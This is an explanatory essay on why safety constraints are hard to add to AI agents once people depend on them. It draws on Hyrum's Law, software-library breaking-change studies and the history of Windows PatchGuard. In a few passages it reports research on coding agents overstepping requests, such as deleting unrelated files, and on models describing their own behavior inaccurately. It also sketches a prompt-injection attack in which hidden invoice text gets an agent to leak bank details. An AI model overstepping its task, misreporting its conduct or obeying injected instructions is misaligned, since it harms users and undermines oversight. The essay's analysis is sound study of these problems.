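# Why safety constraints are hard to add once people depend on an AI agent

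## How people come to depend on what an agent happens to do

An AI agent is a computer system in which a language model works toward a goal that a person sets, choosing its own steps and carrying them out with other software. Companies use agents to write code, answer mail and handle documents. Their makers sometimes add safety constraints after release, such as taking a tool away, making the agent stop and ask, or limiting who may use it. By then people have arranged their work around what the agent did, including behavior nobody promised them, so even a constraint that its maker considers minor can halt that work. Users may then object, find a way around the constraint or press the maker to withdraw it. Software engineers faced a version of this problem long before agents existed, and much of the vocabulary for it comes from them.

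### The parts of an agent

A language model on its own takes in and produces text, but cannot open a file or send an email. According to Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice*, an agent also needs a harness, tools, and an environment of files, websites and systems to work in. The harness is ordinary software around the model. *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) describes its central loop, in which the harness sends the model the current state of the task, searches the model's output for a tool request, runs that tool and returns the result, repeating until the task is complete. Permissions determine which actions the agent may take without a person's confirmation. In Anthropic's apps, a user can set each action to "always allow", "needs approval" or "block".

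Anthropic counts an agent's tools separately from its harness, while OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* uses "agent" and "harness" interchangeably. For questions about constraints, it is most convenient to define the harness broadly as all the software that gives the model its tools, permissions and instructions, and the agent as the model and harness together. If a company changes any part of the harness, the agent will act differently even if the model stays the same. *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (Liu, 2026) cites WildClawBench, a benchmark that keeps the tasks fixed and varies the harness, as evidence that changing only the harness can change the result of the same task.

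In an invented example, the finance office of a furniture wholesaler receives invoices at a shared email address. The office has given an agent access to that inbox, a folder of purchase orders and a spreadsheet. Its only instruction is to process the invoices that came in overnight and prepare the payment list. At six each morning, the agent reads the new invoices, matches each one to its purchase order and fills in the list. Without being asked, it also sorts the list by due date and, when an invoice lacks an order number, writes to the supplier for one.

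After a few months, the treasurer has started paying from the top of the list until she reaches the day's spending limit, which makes sense only if the most urgent invoices come first. The clerk who used to chase missing order numbers now does payroll. At eight o'clock, a script written by a former intern copies the list to the bank's upload page. The treasurer, the clerk and the script are *dependents* of the agent, meaning people, programs or organizations whose work relies on a system's behavior. A system's *installed base* is all the dependents it has when somebody proposes a change. The sorting and the letters to suppliers are *unspecified behavior*, which a system's documentation neither promises nor rules out.

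### Load-bearing agents

An agent is *load-bearing* if removing or restricting it would stop work that people or other systems rely on. Heavy use alone does not establish this. Outages let people see what happens when the agent is unavailable, without having to remove it deliberately.

Wu (2026), in *AIDA*, compiled a registry of 5,868 outages at AI providers and compared it with records of automated trading on Ethereum, a public blockchain that records every trade and every release of a new trading program. On the day of an eight-hour disruption, the number of operators releasing a new program fell to about two thirds of its usual level, then recovered within days. Programs already in operation kept trading as before. Operators depended on AI services to write the programs but not to run them, which fits the speed of the market, since a call to a cloud model takes seconds and a winning trade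 has to go out in milliseconds. Wu also cites a study of customer-support staff who had used an AI assistant all day for several months and kept their faster pace when it went down.

People may not know until a tool is gone whether their work will stop without it or continue at lower quality. For *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026), researchers asked ten frequent users in South Korea to do without language models for four working days. Some postponed tasks until the study was over or dropped them. Others kept going and accepted rougher results, including a graduate student who decided that emails to a professor did not need perfect English. Participants often underestimated how long a job would take unaided. Six of the ten were students and the researchers had screened for heavy use, so the study doesn't show how common such dependence is. It does show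 that work can get worse without stopping, and that people can misjudge beforehand whether theirs will stop.

If the agent stopped running, the finance office would notice the loss of some of its tasks sooner than others. The treasurer would notice at once that there was no payment list at eight. The office might not miss the letters to suppliers for weeks, until the unmatched invoices became overdue.

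### Hyrum's Law

Google's book *Software Engineering at Google* (2020) gives a general rule, called Hyrum's Law, about APIs (application programming interfaces), the sets of commands through which one program uses another. Once an API has enough users, it no longer matters what its contract promises: "all observable behaviors of your system will be depended on by somebody." Hyrum Wright, a Google engineer, observed this over years of maintenance work across the company's code, and his colleague Titus Winters named the rule after him.

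In SE Radio's *Hyrum Wright on Software Engineering at Google* (2024), Wright describes how his team broke a test elsewhere in the company by editing a comment, a line of text that has no effect on what a program does. The edit shifted the line numbers in the file, and somebody had pasted an error message, line number included, into the test. The webcomic xkcd has a more extreme example, transcribed in explain xkcd's *1172*. An update stops a computer from overheating when the user holds down the spacebar, and a man complains because he had set up his editor to treat the rise in temperature as a key press.

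Both are *breaking changes*, changes that make a dependent stop working or work wrongly. They are behavioral breaking changes because the interface stayed the same and only the system's behavior changed. Security can be a reason to make such a change. A hash table, a common way of storing data, returns its items in no promised order, but programmers write code that relies on the order they happen to see. Attackers who know the table's structure can feed it data chosen to slow it down, which gave language designers a reason to scramble the order. According to Google, some programs now use the scrambled order as a crude source of random numbers, so removing the scrambling would break them.

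Before a breaking change, developers usually give notice that something still works but will be removed, which is called *deprecation*. Google uses the word more broadly, for the whole process of moving users off a system and shutting it down. It distinguishes advisory deprecation, which has no deadline, from compulsory deprecation, which has one. Warnings alone seldom get people to move, as experience with software libraries confirms. With unspecified behavior, the maker may not even be able to give a warning, because the notice has to name what will be removed. The maker of an agent cannot announce the end of sorting by due date if nobody there knows that the agent sorts.

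Arithmetic explains much of the law's force. Suppose that each of *n* users relies on a given behavior with probability *p*, and that one user's reliance has no bearing on another's. The chance that a particular user does not rely on it is 1 − *p*. The chance that none of them does is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance that at least one does is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

With *p* = 0.0001, or one user in ten thousand, the chance that at least one user depends on a given behavior is a little under 10% at 1,000 users, about 63% at 10,000 and about 99% at 50,000. The law is a stronger claim because it covers all behaviors. If a system has 100 independent behaviors, each with the same *p*, the chance that every one has at least one user depending on it is about 50% at 50,000 users and above 99% at 100,000.

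Users copy one another, so their chances of depending on a given behavior are not independent. Wright says in SE Radio's interview that engineers learn an unfamiliar API by looking up how colleagues have used it, and Google found that an old system with many existing uses keeps attracting new ones despite deprecation notices. Suppose 10,000 offices use 100 copied templates, with 100 offices per template, and each template has a 0.0001 probability of relying on the behavior. The probability that any office depends on it is then about 1%, compared with 63% if the offices were independent. The expected number of dependent offices is still one, but usually there are none, and about one time in a hundred at least 100 offices depend on the behavior and break together when it changes.

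That calculation holds *p* fixed, but copying can raise it. If the wholesaler's consultant publishes the invoice setup and 500 of those 10,000 offices adopt it, one office in twenty relies on the sort order, rather than the one in ten thousand assumed in the first calculation. A popular template therefore deserves more attention from an agent's maker than the average user does, because it can turn an accidental feature of the agent's output into a standard. The maker could easily miss this by talking to only a handful of customers.

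### Why agents have more unspecified behavior than ordinary software

A conventional program does what its code specifies, and its developers can in principle read that code. An agent's instructions are in ordinary language, which leaves most things out. Schneier and Raghavan, in *Why AI Needs a “Genie Coefficient”*, observe that if you ask a friend for coffee, they will not bring a bag of raw beans, even though you never ruled that out. Models also fill these gaps. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, wrote 60 plausible requirements for three tasks, left some of them out of each prompt and checked whether the output met them anyway. In 41.1% of cases, the models met an unstated requirement more than 98% of the time. A developer who sees a requirement being met has little reason to write it down. But when the model changed, compliance was about twice as likely to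 drop sharply for unstated requirements as for stated ones. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and the stronger ones met unstated requirements more often, so better models probably give people more unstated behavior to rely on. Developers could not simply state everything either, because accuracy fell as the prompt got longer.

An agent's output also varies from run to run. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* defines an agent's behavior as a probability for each possible action in a given situation. Written rules only shift these probabilities. *Breaking the Illusion of Identity in LLM Tooling* (2026), which set seven rules for a model's style, notes that they do not guarantee compliance. If the finance agent writes to suppliers on 97 mornings out of 100, the office will treat the letters as certain. If a later change lowers the figure to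 80, more invoices will go unmatched, and the office may take a long time to work out why, because no feature has disappeared and no error message appears.

People can also come to depend on an agent's initiative. Schneier and Raghavan recount how the programmer Simon Willison asked an agent built on Anthropic's Fable model to track down a stray scroll bar. The agent opened browsers, wrote its own screenshot tool, set up a local web server to take measurements, and found the bug. Much of the research on initiative treats it as a fault. In *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026), Qu, Zhang and colleagues gave four coding agents harmless tasks and recorded actions beyond the request, such as deleting unrelated files. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) analyzed 20,574 real sessions. "Self-initiated overreach" accounted for 10.20% of the symptoms, and developers took over from the agent more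 often in these episodes than in any others. These studies count extra steps that somebody did not want. The letters to suppliers are also extra steps, but the finance office relies on them enough to have reassigned a clerk.

Asking an agent what it does will not produce an accurate list of its unspecified behavior. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compared models' statements about their own behavior with what they did and found almost no correlation (0.04). The models instead described how AI systems in general behave.

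### Three kinds of constraint

Suppose criminals send invoices with hidden text that gets the agent to mail out a customer's bank details. This is prompt injection, an attack that plants instructions in material the agent has to read. The agent's maker has good reason to respond, but any restriction it adds will be a *late constraint*, a safety restriction added after a system has an installed base. A late constraint can remove a power, a behavior or an access right.

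A power is something the agent can do, such as using a tool or opening a folder. If the maker removes an office agent's ability to send email, its emails to suppliers stop that day, but the payment list still arrives. The agent may report an error, so the office at least knows where to look and can have a clerk take over the emails again.

Changing a behavior leaves the agent's tools in place but alters when it uses them. The maker might have the agent refuse to write to outside addresses, or pause and ask first. Even a pause, which sounds milder than removing email altogether, causes trouble here because the agent runs at six, when nobody is in the office to answer. If it waits at the first letter, the list is only half finished at eight, when the intern's script uploads it to the bank. If the agent had paused from the first day, the office would have scheduled the run for nine and never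 written the script. Anthropic acknowledges more generally that an agent that stops at every possible question gives up most of the autonomy that makes it useful, and that users sometimes tune out repeated requests for approval.

An access right concerns who may use the agent. The maker might require a named person with a verified identity to start each run. The morning run starts from a shared account, so the office would lose the letters, the list and the upload. A competitor whose bookkeeper starts the agent by hand might lose only the few minutes that verification takes. Access restrictions therefore affect some users much more than others, and those who are barely affected have little reason to complain.

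Any of these measures would also block actions that aren't fraudulent. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) had participants supervise an agent through a scripted day of 18 actions, 11 that the day's goals required and 7 that went beyond them, such as an unrequested call to the airport. Both kinds included spending money, sending messages and deleting things. A rule against "sending" would have stopped the necessary messages along with the unwanted ones.

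### Three sources of resistance

When the office writes to the maker that the agent no longer works, it may be reporting any of several troubles.

One is real breakage, in which the constraint works as intended and work that relied on the old behavior stops. The half-finished payment list is an example. Making the rule more accurate would not help, because it is meant to cover letters to outside addresses, including these. The office needs time to rearrange its morning, or another way to get order numbers.

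A *false positive* is a permitted action that a safety filter blocks by mistake. Suppose an agent's maker still lets it send email but adds a filter that stops any message containing a bank account number. One supplier's order numbers have as many digits as an account number, so the filter blocks emails that include them. The maker can fix the filter without changing the rule, and any complaints about the blocked emails should then stop.

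The treasurer may also object to the rule itself. She may think the company, not its software supplier, should decide whom the company writes to, even if every letter still goes out on time. Google met similar objections when it removed old code, including "I like this code!" It also found that teams resent a compulsory migration as an unfunded mandate when nobody gives them staff for it, and they can object on those grounds before anything has broken.

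The maker can tell these apart by checking whether the rule was supposed to cover a particular blocked action. If it was not, the block is a false positive. If it was, the maker then needs to find out whether the block stopped any work. Counting complaints will not settle this, because an angry customer has no reason to sort them. The treasurer may put the late list, the blocked letters and her view of the supplier's authority into one email. If the maker treats the email as a bug report, it will repair the filter and find her as angry as before. If it notices only her anger, it may wait for her to get used to the rule while the invoices go unpaid.

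## Software libraries: how often changes break users and warnings go unheeded

A software library is ready-made code that programmers use in their own programs. Its maintainers publish new versions, often without knowing who uses the old ones. Public repositories keep those old versions and record which programs use which libraries, so researchers can count how often a change breaks something and how many people act on a warning. Much of this research uses Maven Central, the main repository for the programming language Java. Other studies look at npm, its counterpart for JavaScript, or at Pharo, a dialect of the older language Smalltalk.

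### Dependencies and version numbers

The intern's script at the furniture wholesaler would probably use libraries too. Suppose it reads the payment list with a spreadsheet library, which uses a date library to interpret the due dates. The spreadsheet library is a *dependency* of the script, meaning the script relies on it. The date library is a *transitive dependency*, because the script relies on it only through the spreadsheet library, and the intern may never have heard of it.

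Now suppose the maintainers of the date library change it to read "03/04" as April 3 instead of March 4. The script still runs without an error, but the bank receives the wrong payment dates.

Semantic versioning is a convention for warning users about such changes. Each version has three numbers, such as 2.4.1. Maintainers raise the last number for a fix (2.4.2, a patch release) and the middle one for a new feature that leaves existing uses intact (2.5.0, a minor release). They raise the first for a change that may break existing uses (3.0.0, a major release). While the first number is zero, any release may break existing uses.

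The new way of reading dates belongs in version 3.0.0. But if the maintainers consider it a bug fix, they will publish it as 2.4.2, and a program that accepts patches automatically will adopt it without anyone deciding to. Venturini, Cogo and colleagues note in *I Depended on You and You Broke Me* that developers often configure npm and similar tools to update dependencies automatically.

### How often a new release could break something

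Raemaekers, van Deursen and Visser (2017), in *Semantic versioning and impact of breaking changes in the Maven repository*, studied a July 2011 snapshot of Maven Central containing about 22,000 libraries. They compared each of 80,589 releases with the previous one, using a tool that looks for changes, such as a deleted function, that prevent existing programs from linking to the library. They found that 30.0% of releases contained at least one such change. Under semantic versioning, minor releases should have had none, but 35.7% of them did, about the same share as major releases.

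They then estimated the damage by inserting each breaking change separately into the old version of a library, recompiling the programs that used it and counting the new errors. They found more than 11 million errors, or about 19 per change, and concluded that breaking changes were widespread and significantly affected users.

Ochoa, Degueule and colleagues (2021), in *Breaking Bad?*, repeated the study on 119,879 upgrades from a September 2018 snapshot and reached a milder result. They found that 83.4% of all upgrades followed semantic versioning, although 20.1% of minor and patch releases still contained a breaking change. To measure the effect on users, they randomly sampled 15,701 cases in which a project used a library that had a newer release. In 7.9% of these cases, upgrading would have broken the project because it used something the release had changed.

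The table gives the share of releases with at least one breaking change.

| Type of release | Original study, data to 2011 | Replication, data to 2011 | Replication, data to 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major | 35.9% | 72.7% | 61.8% |
| Minor | 35.7% | 50.1% | 37.9% |
| Patch | 23.8% | 24.2% | 14.6% |
| Minor and patch together | 29.0% | 30.5% | 20.1% |

On the older data, the two teams agree almost exactly on how often minor and patch releases broke the rules. They disagree about major releases, partly because Ochoa and colleagues used a more accurate tool, kept only libraries with at least one outside user and ignored parts that maintainers had labeled as unstable. The replication also found that the share of minor and patch releases with a breaking change fell from 67.7% in 2005 to 16.0% in 2018. The 83.4% figure is lenient, though, because it counts every major release and every release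 numbered below 1.0 as following the rules, whatever it breaks.

The teams differ most over the damage, which they measured differently. Raemaekers and colleagues counted errors, so a project that calls a deleted function in fifty places adds fifty to the total. They also tested each program against every later version of a library, so a single outdated program could add errors many times over. The replication counted projects and looked only at the next release. The original study also reports a milder figure, that only 6.8% of 48,143 possible updates to library versions used by another program in the repository contained a breaking change.

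A change that could break dependent projects often breaks none, because none of them use the part that changed. Ochoa and colleagues suspect that maintainers mostly alter parts that few people use. A project that does use a changed part is likely to break. Even a small percentage can mean many projects. The most popular library version in their data, commons-io 2.4, had 36,186 dependents, so a change that broke 1% of them would break about 360.

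Sometimes users get a breaking change withdrawn. Raemaekers and colleagues mention JUnit, a library for testing Java programs. Its maintainers introduced breaking changes in a trial release of version 4.12 and reversed them in the next one after users complained.

The Maven figures end in 2018, but the problem has continued. Chen, Bi and colleagues reviewed 97 studies in *Breaking Changes in Software Ecosystems* (2026) and concluded that version numbers still do not reliably show whether an upgrade is safe. They also found that the largest source of breaking changes that affect users is transitive dependencies, the libraries that a program's own libraries rely on. People whose programs break may therefore have no contact with the maintainers who made the change.

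### Changes in behavior that compilers miss

Both Maven studies would have missed the date library's change because their tools compare the functions and data types a library offers, and those stayed the same. *Client–Library Compatibility Testing with API Interaction Snapshots* (2025) explains that no tool can reliably find a behavioral breaking change by reading code without running it. Behavioral changes are the most relevant kind for an AI agent.

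Jayasuriya, Terragni and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Impact of APIs Behavioral Breaking Changes on Client Applications*, looked for such changes by running client projects' tests. They collected 8,086 Java projects whose tests all passed and updated their outdated dependencies one at a time to the latest stable version. They excluded updates that stopped the project from compiling. If a test failed, they ran the tests ten times to rule out chance failures, then went through the intermediate versions to find the one that caused the failure.

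Of 30,548 updates, 704 (2.30%) contained a behavioral change that broke a test. About two thirds of these changes arrived in minor or patch releases, partly because such releases are more common. Major updates were riskier, with 3.52% containing such a change, compared with 2.26% of minor updates. The rate for patch updates was 1.60%, so a patch number does not rule out a change in behavior.

Some of the changes that break programs look trivial. The library jsoup, which handles web pages, stopped putting a slash before the closing bracket of an image tag. Browsers accept the tag with or without the slash, but the change can break a program that compares the text character by character. In another case, a test that expected a web server to report success got "not found" after an update.

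The true rate must be higher than 2.30%, because tests catch only breaks in the behavior they check. Jayasuriya and colleagues also excluded 43% of their candidate projects because those projects had no tests. Even at a 2.3% chance of breaking a test per update, a project that made 30 updates would have about a 50% chance of at least one break, assuming the updates were independent.

About 59% of the distinct failures were errors that stopped a test partway. The other 41% were wrong results, which were detected because somebody had recorded the correct answer beforehand. The finance office hasn't recorded correct answers for its agent, so it could easily miss a change in the sort order.

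The gap between possible and actual damage also exists for changes in behavior. Mostafa and colleagues, cited by Ochoa and colleagues, found behavioral incompatibilities in 76.5% of the library releases they examined. The samples and methods differ too much to compare this directly with the 2.30% figure, but the size of the gap suggests that most behavioral changes go unnoticed, either because nobody relies on the old behavior or because nobody tests for it. The figures can't show which explanation is right, though the two have very different consequences for users.

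Maintainers often don't regard a change in behavior as breaking. *Microservice API Evolution in Practice* (2023) reports interviews with 17 practitioners who work on microservices, programs that run on a server and answer requests from other programs. All 17 counted deleting or renaming something as a breaking change, but only five treated a behavioral change, such as a different time zone in a timestamp, as potentially breaking. Some deliberately changed behavior to avoid altering the interface. These services run on their maker's servers, as most AI models do, so they are a closer comparison for AI agents than anything in the Maven data. A team that reviews only interface changes could ship a new refusal or an extra confirmation step without asking who relies on the old behavior.

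### How people respond to deprecation

Java maintainers deprecate a function by labeling it, which triggers a warning for programmers who use it. Raemaekers and colleagues found that maintainers of libraries in Maven used these labels improperly. Some deprecated functions and never removed them, while others removed functions without deprecating them first. As a result, programmers can often ignore a warning without harm, and heeding every warning doesn't protect them from removals that come without notice.

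Early evidence on users' reactions comes from Robbes and colleagues (2012), who studied more than 2,600 Smalltalk systems. These contained 577 deprecated methods (Smalltalk's term for functions) and 186 deprecated classes, which are larger units of code. According to Ochoa and colleagues, between 7% and 14% of the deprecated items, depending on the kind, affected other projects. Here too, most changes caused no harm, so for most deprecated items a lack of response may mean that there was nothing to do.

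When a change called for action, developers acted slowly or in their own way. Kula, German and colleagues (2017), in *Do Developers Update Their Library Dependencies?*, cite a later study of Pharo by Hora and colleagues, in which 53% of the changes examined caused a reaction, but only in 5% of the systems. Sawant and colleagues (2018), who studied Java, and Robbes and colleagues both found that affected projects seldom made systematic changes. Many deleted the code that used the old function or devised their own solution.

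A maintainer who counts the projects still using a deprecated function could easily misread a drop in that number, because it falls when a project moves to the recommended replacement, but also when a project drops a feature or adopts a workaround. If the function was insecure, a homemade substitute might be just as insecure, and the maintainer could no longer see it.

### How people respond to security advisories

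A security advisory is a public notice that a particular version of a library has a flaw attackers can exploit. It usually names a repaired version. That update is a safety measure, and users must install it to be protected.

Kula and colleagues traced the use of 2,736 library versions in 4,659 Java projects on GitHub, a site where programmers publish their code. For each version, they took the largest number of systems that had ever used it at one time and calculated what share still used it at the end of the study. The average was 81.5%, which shows how slowly people leave a version but doesn't directly measure security. The paper's abstract describes the figure more broadly, as the share of systems that kept outdated dependencies.

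The study also followed five security advisories about Apache Software Foundation libraries, and the responses varied widely. The number of systems using a flawed version of commons-beanutils fell from 19 in April 2014, when the advisory appeared, to 11 by the following January. The repaired version was a small, compatible update. Use of a flawed version of commons-httpclient rose from 165 systems to 209 after its advisory. Avoiding that flaw required switching to a redesigned successor, and the first repair in the successor was incomplete. After a second advisory, use fell only from 215 to 212.

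Two cases with such small numbers cannot prove that the effort of upgrading made the difference, but the developers' own explanations also suggest that it did. The researchers identified 120 projects that had not responded to the advisories, could contact 64 and received 16 replies. Eleven of the 16 had not known about the flaw, and eleven projects updated. Others said they used the library only in tests, where the flaw could do no harm, or that features for paying customers came first. One wrote that keeping up with all the vulnerabilities would be a full-time job and that most did not apply.

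With only 16 replies, the share who did not know is at best a rough indication. To an outsider, these projects would have seemed to be refusing a safety fix, but most of those who answered had missed the notice. If customers stay on an unsafe setting, an agent's maker should check that they have heard of the alternative before concluding that they object to it.

*Roseau* (2025), which describes a tool for finding breaking changes, argues that developers also delay upgrades when they expect breakage, and so may miss security patches. This is plausible, but Raemaekers and colleagues found little sign of it in Maven. The correlation between how many versions a program lagged behind and how many breaking changes the newer versions contained was never above 0.15. They suggest that developers may not know in advance which releases contain breaking changes. If so, avoiding breaking changes in a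 security release will do little to speed its adoption unless users can tell that it is safe to install.

### Who pays for a breaking change

Every breaking change creates work for somebody. Maintainers can do it themselves by keeping the old function alongside the new one and checking each release for compatibility before publishing it. The developers of Apache Commons, a widely used family of Java libraries, run this check automatically on every release. Maintainers can also leave the work to existing users, who have to rewrite their programs. If the old functions stay forever, later adopters have to learn an interface full of outdated functions and work out which ones to avoid.

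Bogart and colleagues (2021) interviewed developers in three programming communities, then extended the comparison to 18, and found that local customs shift the work of dealing with changes from one group to another. In Eclipse, a platform for programming tools, maintainers do much of it by making sure old extensions still run. In npm, maintainers change things more freely, and users adapt when they upgrade. In CRAN, the repository for the statistical language R, the current versions of packages are supposed to work together, so when one changes, the maintainers of packages that rely on it must adapt promptly.

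The people who decide on a change often gain from it. For *Why and How Java Developers Break APIs* (2018), researchers emailed developers to ask why they had made breaking changes. The main reasons were to support new features, simplify the interface and make the code easier to maintain. Chen and colleagues likewise found that maintenance and design improvements account for more breaking changes than new features do. Users therefore have some grounds to suspect that they are doing extra work for the maintainers' convenience.

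A safety constraint may benefit people who neither make nor use the agent. For instance, a ban on emails to outside addresses would protect the wholesaler's customers but make more work for the finance office. The office could accept that the danger is real and still ask why it should do all of that work. The agent's maker could take on some of it by building a safe way to request order numbers.

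### What carries over to hosted agents

The maker of a hosted agent (one that runs on its maker's servers) is at least as likely as a library's maintainers to misjudge which changes are minor. Library maintainers have a published interface and automatic tools for comparing versions, yet they still publish patches that change behavior and break users' code. An agent's maker can't compare versions this way, because so much of what customers rely on is unspecified.

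People who use AI agents will probably miss notices too, especially if they depend on an agent indirectly. If a consultant set up the wholesaler's agent, the maker's emails may go to the consultant, much as the intern would never see a notice about the date library. But the maker of a hosted service can put the notice in the product itself, where the people who use it every day will see it.

The low breakage rates of 7.9% and 2.30% are a poor guide to the effects of broad changes to an agent. A library has many separate functions, and deleting one affects only the programs that call it. Changing an agent's model or general instructions can affect every task that every customer gives it. A narrow constraint, such as blocking one rarely used tool, may well affect as few people as a typical library change.

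The biggest difference is that a library's user can stay on the old version, which developers call pinning. The 7.9% of cases in the Maven sample would have broken if the projects had upgraded, but nothing forced them to. Pinning lets people avoid a change that would hurt them without arguing with anyone, which is one reason maintainers can publish so many breaking changes without constant protest. It also explains how a flawed version can keep gaining users after a security advisory.

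Customers of a hosted service usually cannot stay on an old version for long. Kim (2026) writes in *When the Model Retires* that a retired model "cannot be pinned and kept." If the maker of a hosted agent adds a constraint for everyone, nobody remains on the unsafe version through ignorance or lack of time, so the slow response that Kula and colleagues found is no longer a problem. But any work that relied on the old behavior breaks on the same day, and customers who would have quietly kept an old library have to complain, find a workaround or leave. The maker can soften this by running both versions for a while, but if the constraint closes a security hole, the hole stays open for every customer who has not yet moved.

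## Windows and Android: taking powers away from installed programs

The owner of a computer or phone can put off a new version of its operating system for a while, much as a programmer can keep using an old library. But once the new version is installed, its rules apply to every program on the machine, even if the program's developers haven't prepared for them. Microsoft and Google have both used new versions to remove powers that existing programs relied on. Microsoft stopped programs from altering the core of Windows, and Google stopped Android apps from obtaining all their permissions at installation. Both companies exempted existing programs at first, but they defined the exemption differently.

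### How antivirus products altered the Windows kernel

The *kernel* is the central part of an operating system. It manages memory, starts programs and connects software to the hardware. Most programs run outside it, in *user mode*, where Windows can close one that fails and keep running. Drivers, which operate devices or add low-level functions, can run in *kernel mode*, with the same powers as the kernel. An error there can crash the whole computer with a blue screen.

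Antivirus products monitor other programs, and some did this by changing the kernel while it ran. Microsoft's developer FAQ *Kernel patch protection* describes a common method. A program starts another by calling a kernel service named NtCreateProcess. The kernel looks up the service's number in a table to find the memory address of the service's code, then runs that code. An antivirus product could replace the address in the table with the address of its own code. Every request to start a program then went first to the antivirus product, which could refuse it or pass it to the original code.

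Developers call this kernel patching, which is unrelated to the patch releases that fix bugs in a library. Microsoft had never documented it, and the Microsoft architect Scott Field wrote in *An Introduction to Kernel Patch Protection* that the company had always discouraged it. Vendors built products on it anyway, so products can come to depend on behavior even when the system's maker advises against using it.

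Criminals used the same technique. A rootkit, a malicious program that hides itself and other malware, could alter the kernel so that neither the user nor the antivirus product would find it. Microsoft's crash reports also showed that software that patched the kernel, malicious or not, was a common cause of system crashes.

### PatchGuard and the exemption for 32-bit Windows

In 2005 Microsoft released editions of Windows XP and Windows Server 2003 for x64 processors, the 64-bit chips that were beginning to replace 32-bit ones in ordinary PCs. These editions included Kernel Patch Protection, usually called PatchGuard. It checks whether anything has modified the kernel's code or certain structures the kernel relies on, such as the table of services and the table that tells the processor which code to run when a device needs attention. If PatchGuard finds a change, it shuts the computer down.

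Microsoft provided no list of approved products and no switch to turn the protection off. The only exception is for developers who attach a kernel debugger, a tool for inspecting the kernel as it runs. Microsoft told anyone whose driver no longer worked to rewrite it using documented interfaces, or to email a dedicated address if none of those interfaces met their needs.

PatchGuard did not apply to 32-bit Windows, where most of the affected products ran. Field gives compatibility as the reason. Microsoft could be strict on x64 with little added disruption, because the change of processor had already broken the old drivers. Microsoft's *Kernel patch protection for x64-based operating systems* calls the x64 edition of Windows Server 2003 "a new platform that requires new drivers." Vendors had to rewrite their drivers anyway and could leave out the kernel patching. *Windows Internals*, in the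 section O'Reilly publishes as *Kernel Patch Protection*, adds that Microsoft acted before many outside companies had built products for the new platform.

This was an *exemption for existing users*, meaning that the constraint applied only to newcomers, in this case computers running a new kind of Windows. The exemption kept existing installations working but left them unprotected, so in 2006 most Windows users still had a kernel that a rootkit could patch.

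The exemption had no end date, but it shrank as people replaced their computers. Windows 11, released in 2021, has no 32-bit edition. Microsoft ended regular support for Windows 10, the last version that had one, in October 2025, about twenty years after the exemption began.

### Symantec, McAfee and the European Commission

In 2006, a year after PatchGuard's release, the antivirus companies publicly fought Microsoft as it prepared to launch Windows Vista. They objected mainly to PatchGuard, which would reach many more people as they bought 64-bit computers with Vista, and to the Windows Security Center, a panel that warned users if their computer had no working antivirus program or firewall. The panel competed with the vendors' own control panels. Vista also introduced User Account Control, which asks for approval before a program makes system-wide changes, but this was not among their main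 objections.

McAfee took out a full-page advertisement in the *Financial Times*, according to the blog post *McAfee, Symantec Think Vista Unfair* (2006). The vendors argued that Microsoft was denying them access to the core of the operating system for the first time, and that customers would be less safe. InternetNews' *Security vendors have a Vista bone to pick* reports Symantec's complaint that PatchGuard would stop its features for blocking malicious behavior from working. A Symantec spokesperson also said Microsoft had "rigged PatchGuard to blue-screen a customer" if a program tried to get around it.

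PatchGuard was designed to disable a method the companies' products used, so the breakage they reported was real. They also disputed Microsoft's right to make the rule. In Virus Bulletin's *McAfee joins Vista battle* (2006), McAfee accuses Microsoft of using its control of the kernel to lock out other vendors. Microsoft had started selling its own antivirus subscription that year, so it was setting the terms for its competitors.

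Symantec demanded the same access that Microsoft's own developers had. Field answered that Microsoft's security products already had to obey the same rule and use the same interfaces. But a uniform rule can still favor the company that writes it, if that company does not have to change its own products. Analysts quoted by IT World Canada pointed out that PatchGuard did not affect Microsoft's products because Microsoft did not sell the kind of intrusion-prevention software that relied on patching.

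The vendors' claims also call for some skepticism. *Security, Hypocrisy and the Kernel Patching Spat*, an opinion article in Channel Insider, notes that Microsoft had not applied PatchGuard to 32-bit Windows, largely out of consideration for companies like McAfee, yet an open letter from McAfee's chief executive gave the impression that it covered every edition of Vista.

Field rejected the obvious compromise of letting trusted vendors keep patching. Windows had no reliable way to tell a trusted product from a malicious one, and an attacker could bundle a trusted product with malware to borrow its privileges. An honest vendor's patch could also crash the computer as easily as a criminal's. The argument about crashes is the hardest to answer, because better identity checks would not prevent them.

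Symantec lobbied the European Commission, which enforces EU competition law, to require access for outside vendors. The Commission had fined Microsoft more than $600 million in 2004. In September 2006 a Commission spokesperson, Jonathan Todd, warned Microsoft that some of Vista's security features could conflict with EU competition rules. Mail & Guardian's *Antivirus vendors raise threats over Vista in Europe* (2006) reports that Microsoft feared it might have to delay Vista in Europe or sell a less secure version there. The warning was enough to make Microsoft negotiate, even though as of early October neither vendor had filed a formal complaint and the Commission had taken no formal action.

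In mid-October Microsoft announced changes to satisfy the Commission and regulators in South Korea. Redmond Channel Partner's *McAfee Claims Foul on Vista Security Code* (2006) describes an interface that would turn off the Security Center's alerts when a rival's control panel was present. The article also says vendors would be able to bypass or disable PatchGuard, but Microsoft ruled that out in its answers to developers. Microsoft promised new documented kernel interfaces that would do what vendors had been patching the kernel to do.

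Field lists some substitutes that already existed: a system for inspecting network traffic, a way for drivers to take part in file operations, and notifications about changes to the registry, the database in which Windows keeps its settings. Others came after Vista's release. With Service Pack 1, in early 2008, Microsoft gave drivers a supported way to detect each new process and stop it from starting, which was the purpose of the altered NtCreateProcess entry. For more than a year, vendors on 64-bit Vista had neither the old method nor a full replacement. This was probably tolerable because there were few 64-bit users.

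PatchGuard itself survived. Microsoft gave up its control over the alerts and agreed to build interfaces, but kept the ban on modifying the kernel.

### The CrowdStrike outage

PatchGuard stopped drivers from altering the kernel, but drivers could still run inside it. Security companies moved their products to drivers that used the documented interfaces. On July 19, 2024, one of these drivers crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers.

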